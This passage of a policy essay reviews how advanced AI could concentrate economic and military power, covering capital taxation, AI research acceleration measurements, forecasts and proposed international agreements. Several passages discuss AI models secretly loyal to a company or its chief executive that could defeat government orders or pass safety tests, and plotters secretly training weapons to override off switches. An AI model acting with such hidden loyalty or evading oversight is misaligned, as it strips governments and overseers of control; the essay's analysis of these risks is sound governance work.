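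Poor countries would have the same problem as poor households. Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. If labour no longer matters, they can no longer catch up this way, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Natural resources would help only some poor countries, since about 5% of world income goes to the owners of such resources.

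### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income could rise a long way, for example from about 30% to 70%, and then stop before reaching 100%. Labour's share would approach zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there was.

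Rapid progress in AI lets machines replace people, but it also makes older machines obsolete quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year. If savers also want a return of 3% to 5% a year for waiting to spend their money, as Albrecht assumes, new chips have to earn 33% to 35% a year to be worth buying. Once chips are so plentiful that they earn less, investors stop adding to the stock. Albrecht's objection makes a complete loss of labour income less certain, but capital owners who received 70% of the economy's income would still be very powerful.

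People might also keep paying for human work because a human does it, as they do at concerts. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a weak preference of this kind can keep labour's share high. In one example, a person's satisfaction is:

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services only one. But people can have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing, while human services stay scarce. Prices depend on the value of the last unit, so if L stays at 1, labour receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

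Trammell doubts this will happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and patented inventions. Rivals may never feel they have enough weapons or lawyers, and someone who wants to live longer or give to charity can always use more capital. Human services also take up customers' time, which they may prefer to spend on better entertainment from machines. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of American GDP, and even if that share rose enormously, a few stars might earn most of it.

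High wages would not necessarily restore workers' political power either. The general strike of 1920 helped bring down Kapp by stopping trains and power stations, and a strike by musicians would have had much less effect.

### Taxes, seizure and careless heirs

Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones.

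In the example of the two households, a yearly tax of about 3.7% on the high saver's wealth would stop the gap from growing if capital earned 10%. At a 30% return, the tax would have to be about 9.7%. Both figures assume that the high saver keeps saving 80% of its income. The tax might lead it to save less, which would slow growth in an economy that depends on accumulating capital.

The household could also invest abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new savings in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country in around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere.

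Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to set such taxes together. Today the United States can pressure tax havens. In 2010, it threatened a 30% tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that hid American accounts. But a haven that attracted enough automated factories might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Taxing land would avoid capital flight, but natural resources receive too small a share of income to pay for much redistribution.

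Albrecht instead objects that taxing capital heavily before AI has replaced most labour could hurt the people the tax was meant to help, unless governments gave them enough of the proceeds. While people still work, capital makes them more productive, so a tax that discourages investment also lowers their wages.

L Rudolf L doubts that governments will redistribute much. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which attributes large past reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Companies and countries racing to use AI would want to attract owners of capital rather than tax them. A basic income would also be hard to extend to foreigners, and only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

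Voters might also lose control of the government. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some political power even if the economy didn't need them, because they could still do damage. One reader replied that biological weapons, the main example, threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that the threat would give such a state a reason to want fewer people around.

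A government could seize private owners' capital. This wouldn't require central planning, because AI managers could still compete with one another under state ownership. The owners' power would pass to whoever controlled the state, so citizens without jobs would depend on elections to get their share. If the leader also had an AI army that obeyed nobody else, citizens might have no way to enforce an election result.

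Owners could lose their property in other ways. *On Owning Galaxies* objects that the idea of OpenAI shares one day buying moons and galaxies assumes that property rights will survive superintelligence. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people could live off an AI economy indefinitely just because they owned it at the start. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay summarises the reasoning: fast progress keeps creating new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than people which ones to buy. The human share could then shrink towards zero, which would end the advantage of today's rich without helping anyone else.

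In the past, heirs often squandered family fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect some families to keep doing so, but without wages or new businesses to run, those families could probably never recover. Other families would try to protect their fortunes with trusts that stop descendants from spending the money quickly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but if capital earned 30%, a foundation that spent the minimum would still grow by more than 20% a year. The share of wealth that careless heirs lost would therefore go to careful heirs rather than to people who had started with nothing. A law requiring rich people to spend more could slow this concentration of wealth.

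Writers disagree about how likely a permanent upper class is. L Rudolf L considers it the default outcome. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) treats the case in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions as unlikely but very bad. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance for everyone. One of L Rudolf L's readers thought Alexander was relying too much on the rich being generous to strangers.

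### Could one company outgrow the world?

In an appendix to the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson asks whether a single company could do the same. He thinks this is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

A company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before its rivals do, using the resulting lead to attract investment, and buying most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. While the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, after adjusting for quality.

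The company would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy enough. It would have to build factories and robots that could make more of themselves. If it started with $1 trillion of them and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

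Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI. At that rate, reaching $400 trillion would take almost nine years. Even with a doubling every three months, it would take more than two years. He later found the idea more plausible, because the company would be using the much stronger AI available after a software intelligence explosion.

One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can simply refuse sales that would help rivals copy its technology. But the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in, since that much industry could be turned into weapons. Davidson imagines the company fighting antitrust cases in court, warning that any disruption would damage the economy, and trying to make officials depend on its services.

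Christiano's point that governments can confiscate a dominant firm's assets holds only if someone carries out the order. If the police, the army and the courts all used the company's models, and those models were secretly loyal to the company, the order could be useless. Buying AI from several developers would help, but if the company had a monopoly, the government would have no serious competitors to buy from.

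### Amodei's checks on governments and companies

In June 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He was therefore proposing limits on his own company and on a government that regulates it and buys from it.

Amodei proposes that courts, legislatures and senior officers should oversee governments' autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them, so that these don't simply obey every order. A judge or legal panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise lawful oversight. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans in the United States. He would also stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies, because AI could use it to work out people's private thoughts. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right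 to AI advice at least as good as the government's.

Someone staging a coup would ignore a ban on using AI weapons inside the country. The ban could still help if it kept police forces from buying such weapons, or if the weapons had an off switch that their commander couldn't override. A plotter who had secretly trained the weapons could defeat the switch too.

Amodei suggests wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also mentions giving everyone an investment account. People would then own some capital, rather than relying only on a basic income that governments could stop paying.

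His ideas for companies are less developed. He names Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should look for stronger mechanisms. He also wants outsiders to test the most powerful models and the government to have the authority to block dangerous ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A model that secretly obeyed its developer's chief executive could pass all of them, unless the testers treated this hidden loyalty as a loss of control.

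## Is there a single threshold, and when could it be crossed?

A country is past the threshold when it can no longer catch up with the leader by its own efforts. This depends on the country as well as the leader, so there can't be one date for all countries. Mali may already be past it, while China may never reach it. Many writers still look for a single event that would mark it, and they have suggested several.

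### What could mark it

The simplest threshold would be a level of capability, such as AGI. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was once a threshold of this kind. People talked about it for decades, but OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) points out that not much in the world changed when AI passed it. Reaching AGI first might not matter much either if a rival got there a few months later, unless the leader used those months to do something the rival couldn't undo.

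The automation of AI research might matter more, because it could start an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say this milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. China might then have an intelligence explosion at about the same time as the country it stole from, and neither would have crossed the threshold.

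Another possible marker is a self-sustaining robot economy, in which robots mine, build factories, make chips and produce more robots without human workers. A leader with such an economy would no longer need ASML's machines or German factories, so other countries would lose most of their bargaining power. But a follower could run out of options long before then, for example if the leader had already disabled the follower's nuclear forces.

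In Sytsma's model, the threshold is a change in feedback, after which a lead widens on its own instead of fading. Nothing visible has to happen when it is crossed. Suppose one bloc is twice as rich per person as another. If the gap, measured as a logarithm, shrinks by 10% a year, the leader is 1.87 times as rich after one year and 1.27 times after ten. If it grows by 10% a year, the leader is 2.14 times as rich after one year and six times after ten. Economic statistics might not show the difference in the first year, because they can be off by more than that. In 2007 the World Bank cut its estimate of the size of China's economy by about 40%.

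Sytsma therefore advises governments to watch for changes in feedback rather than capability milestones. They could track how quickly AI use is growing, how much the leader invests in hardware, and how much widespread use improves the leader's models. Knowing which feedback is at work would also help a follower choose a response, since measures that might stop a lead based on hardware spending would do little against an intelligence explosion.

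Because AGI could arrive gradually and out of sight, CNAS recommends tracking its inputs as well as important levels of performance. Foreign governments can count data centres more easily than they can test unreleased models, but they can't tell from the outside whether the chips are used for serving customers or for research.

### A gradual lead can be decisive too

In the most dramatic version of an intelligence explosion, one project goes from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone can respond. Paul Christiano has long expected a more gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. That might seem to prevent anyone from getting far ahead, because many companies and countries would be at nearly the same level.

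Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, disputed this in 2019. He argued that during the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's might have been able to dominate them. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a leader could extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while learning from everyone else's.

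Kokotajlo's argument assumes that AI will speed up copying less than it speeds up invention. If it speeds up both equally, rivals will also catch up 10 to 100 times faster, and a lead that used to last seven months might last only days or weeks. So far, the best Chinese models have stayed months behind, even though progress on Epoch AI's index more than doubled in speed after September 2024. This supports Kokotajlo's assumption only weakly, because AI doing research wasn't the main cause of the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented.

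Kokotajlo has also argued that humanity could lose most of its ability to reduce the risks from AI years before economic growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. The example is selective, since Europeans conquered most of Africa after growth had accelerated, but it shows that a large shift in power can come before a large change in growth. Similarly, AI might be good enough at hacking or persuasion to shift power while most firms were still working out how to use it.

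Christiano expects growth to accelerate first, because companies can put AI products on the market within months, before much better AI arrives. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether he is right. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is less than 0.1% of world output.

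Such a small share could grow quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing fast, made up more of the total. From July 2026, revenue would pass 5% of world output in about two years if it kept growing eightfold a year, or in about three and a half years at the 2024 rate. AI would hardly show up in growth statistics until near the end of either period.

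### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

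METR's main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from companies other than Anthropic lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

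METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress except for one jump, at Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A foreign government that relied on public tests could easily have missed it, as CNAS feared.

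Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had reached a numerical threshold in its own safety policy, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

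In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the twofold threshold.

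At the start of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. So even the people with the best data could only narrow the crossing down to a period of about four months.

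### What a doubling requires

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers have to get nine times as much done (3²) to find better algorithms three times as fast. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' work by about 10, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

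Such reports may be unreliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) wrote that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it, which is what METR found six months later.

The amount of code engineers write is an even weaker measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives a reason. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every result also requires a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then only double their output. If they write eight times as much code, either much of it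 adds little or AI has sped up the other half of their work too.

OpenAI's data show that AI still does some parts of research badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 working days for every day of human work. But high-level planning was only a tiny fraction of their output, and people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

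Figures OpenAI published in November show that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers. Udinmwen (*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, though OpenAI still described people as central to the work.

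For the longer tasks, the odds of success rose about 3.6-fold in seven months. If they kept rising at that rate, agents would complete about two thirds of such tasks by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't cover all their work. Errors also add up over longer projects. If a project required five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish it unaided about 2% of the time.

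None of this shows that the United States is pulling away from China, because Chinese companies also use AI for research and nobody has published a study like METR's about any of them.

### What forecasters expect, and how well they have done

Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026.

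Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

AI gained capabilities years earlier than forecasters expected, but their forecasts about the economy were much more accurate. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. They also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

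In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. They later revised the figure to about 75%. After METR's report appeared, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in the scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

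| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, simple extrapolation | Superintelligence | Within a year of November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* at 65% speed | Progress from automated coding to superintelligence | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
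| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's economists | AI that can run companies, and robots for nearly all physical tasks | 14% chance by 2030 |
| Survey of 2,778 AI experts, 2023 | AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks | Even odds by 2047 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the economists' scenario includes robots and OpenAI's doesn't. Lifland and colleagues also assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development. Most of their methods pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028, but the methods aren't independent. Most rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in that evidence would affect nearly all of them.

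Forecasters may also overcorrect. Eighteen months of underestimates are good evidence that the old forecasts were too slow, but they don't establish that the new ones are right. Less than three months before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Researchers have expected too much before, as when Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines could do any work a person could do.

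### From research to factories, weapons and lasting control

After automating research, a leader would still have to turn better AI into industry or weapons, and then make its position hard to reverse. The table gives two illustrative timelines. The doubling times, three months in the fast case and one year in the slow case, come from the debate over Davidson's essay. The other delays are invented.

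| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | End of 2027 | End of 2032 |
| Robots can build and run factories | End of 2028 | End of 2042 |
| A thousand times as many robots | Mid-2031 | End of 2052 |

The two cases' dates for automated research are five years apart, but their dates for industrial dominance are more than 21 years apart, so most of the uncertainty about the later date comes from robots and factories.

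American aircraft production in the Second World War matches the slower doubling time. Factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled about once a year. Part of that growth came from converting car plants, which a country could do only once. Robots that built more robots could keep output doubling for longer, but no such robots exist yet.

Military conversion takes even longer in peacetime. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Hacking is the main exception, since it needs no new factories. An attacker could start looking for security bugs as soon as they had access to a model like Mythos Preview. The military stage could therefore begin before a robot economy exists, and even before AI has taken over research.

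Political control can also change hands quickly. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and had banned every other party by July. But his defeat in 1945 shows that fast entrenchment at home doesn't make a regime permanent. To dominate others indefinitely, a country would also have to keep stopping rival AI programmes everywhere and solve the alignment problem. So the leading country might be dominant for years before it could make its dominance permanent, if it ever could. But a weaker country that had already lost its weapons or its independence could do little to end that dominance in the meantime.

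### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it is. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

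The switch to electric power in factories involved this kind of delay. At first, many factories used one large electric motor to drive the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work. Better motors alone would not have brought those gains much sooner. A ministry or an army that adopts AI may similarly have to change its rules, training and chain of command before it benefits much.

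The evidence from 2026 fits this view fairly well. METR measured a doubling on well-specified tasks, OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning, and AI's effects on GDP were still small. But the same evidence also fits Kokotajlo's view that economic growth lags behind capability, so it doesn't show whether institutions will hold AI back for two years or for decades.

Institutions may also have less influence over the stages that matter most for a lead. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or armies to reorganise, and it could build new factories around AI instead of converting old ones. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 AI chips into a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. War could speed up governments too, as it did in the 1940s.

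If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, the gap between countries could still grow, because some governments and firms adapt faster than others. The country with the best models might not be the one that gained. A country that was behind would also have time to copy reforms that worked elsewhere and to recover from a bad start.

### How much time is left to act?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that AI would take over AI research in less than 14 months. Governments seldom act that fast. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force more than three years later. Sytsma warns that the time for action may be shorter than a normal policy cycle, and recommends that governments prepare options in advance so they can act quickly when the feedback changes.

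Companies could extend the period by slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said this while METR was measuring how much his own company had sped up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for a voluntary slowdown and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

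A partial slowdown may gain less time than it seems to. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the company's reinforcement learning teams used 59% less computing power for Astra-class models. But OpenAI used more for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

If Kokotajlo is right that progress will be gradual, there is no single deadline for action. A follower would lose its options one at a time, perhaps first the ability to protect its computer networks, then its bargaining power over chips, and finally its nuclear deterrent. Each month of delay would also put the follower further behind as progress accelerated. At twice the old pace, a three-month delay lets the leader make as much progress as it used to make in six months.

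Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view implies a period of years or decades. Waiting would still be risky, because the institutions that slow AI's spread would also be slow to adopt protections against it. They recommend institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

The length of the period also determines what a follower can do. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips, took more than four years to go from announcing its first factory in Arizona to producing chips there in volume. A country that began today without TSMC's knowledge would need longer. With ten years, it could try to build its own AI industry. If it had only one, it would have to buy access to the leader's AI, steal it, join an alliance or negotiate limits on its use.

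## What could an international agreement do before the gap is fixed?

A country that is falling behind can bargain with the leader only while it has something to offer or withhold, such as chipmaking machines or a rival AI programme. Four proposals differ in what the weaker country would get in return.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which companies could keep developing more advanced AI as long as it passed inspection. In *What an international project to develop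 AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill wants several governments to build AGI together. Amodei wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who joins | How members check compliance | What happens to the existing power difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then everyone else | They track and inspect chips and interview researchers | The US lead stops growing |
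| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training above a compute threshold, unless it passes audits | Any country | Safety institutes audit models, security and company governance | The leader stays ahead unless auditors stop it |
| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | Frontier training outside a joint project | The United States and eight allies, then others | They oversee large training runs and share kill switches | The United States gets most of the votes, and others get a share |
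| Amodei's coalition | Outsiders' access to chips | Democracies, then countries that meet their standards | They coordinate export controls and safety rules | The gap between members and outsiders widens |

### Halting before superintelligence

MIRI's agreement measures a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Members would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would rule out training another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing models.

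Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 would take a week to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the banned one.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. The computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a little over four years after signing, an unmonitored run of just under 10²² FLOP could achieve what took 10²⁴ at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

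The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project that broke the rules. Everyone else would live under limits that only the council could change, so the agreement could restrain the rivalry between the two powers while giving them joint authority over other countries.

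Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead under the agreement. But it might keep more of that lead than they suggest, because it would still have its existing models and the chips to run them.

The plan may already need stronger measures than it did in November 2025. It mainly controls training, because Scher and colleagues hoped to stop AI development before AI could do much AI research. They accept that after that point, governments would also have to control how people used AI, which would be more intrusive. METR's finding that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that AI is close to that point or has passed it.

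### Inspecting first and pausing if necessary

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, development above a compute threshold could continue as long as auditors found the risks acceptable. An international network of government safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. In early 2025, most of these institutes belonged to the United States and its partners, so China would have to trust inspectors from rival countries or insist on adding its own.

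Proposals differ widely on the threshold. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while MacAskill's project would set it at 10²⁷, a million times the lowest figure. Because algorithms improve, one proposal would have members review the threshold every year, and some researchers want a review every couple of months.

Auditors would also need a standard for what counts as acceptable. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that present tests can't certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe. Auditors may rarely stop anyone if they have to prove danger, but requiring developers to prove safety when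 nobody knows how would make the conditional treaty much like MIRI's halt.

A pause would usually affect the leader first, because the leader would be first to build something dangerous. If its rival were seven months behind and progressing as fast as the leader had, a seven-month pause would erase the lead. The leader could accept this if the same limit would stop the rival once the rival reached it, but the leader would have to be sure of that before pausing.

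### Building AGI together

MacAskill models his project on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. A big enough lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

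The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would split 10% for free, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. If every country qualified for the free shares, Ethiopia would get about 0.1%, roughly a 500th of the American holding.

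The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders' agreement might matter more, because the United States could reach two thirds by itself. It would have 67.5% of the votes if companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted.

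MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights so that six founding countries would have to act together to unlock them.

The standard cryptographic way to divide a key like this is to hide it as the point where a curve crosses an axis, and give each founder a different point on the curve. With the right type of curve, any six founders can combine their points to find the key, but five can't learn anything about it. However, the project has to unlock the weights to use the model, and whoever controls the computers might copy them then.

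MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to the plan partly because it would "entrench its dominance in AI", share the cost and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. He offers the plan tentatively, as the best way he can see to stop one country from controlling superintelligence alone.

Intelsat, the international satellite organization, is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Its American member started with a 61% share, but the permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. MacAskill's draft similarly calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. But AGI, unlike satellites, might let the United States do without its partners by the end of those five years.

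### A coalition with an open door

Amodei's coalition would require less of the leader. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate safety rules, and work together on drones and cyberdefence. They would have to reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, so Germany or Japan could not vote to restrain an American AI project.

The coalition would try to make joining steadily more attractive and staying out less so. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. A small country might gain a lot by joining early. But the Chinese government would have to give up some of its methods of control to qualify, so it would more likely stay out and keep racing, with more reason to steal or sabotage what it couldn't buy.

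### A treaty that made a difference permanent

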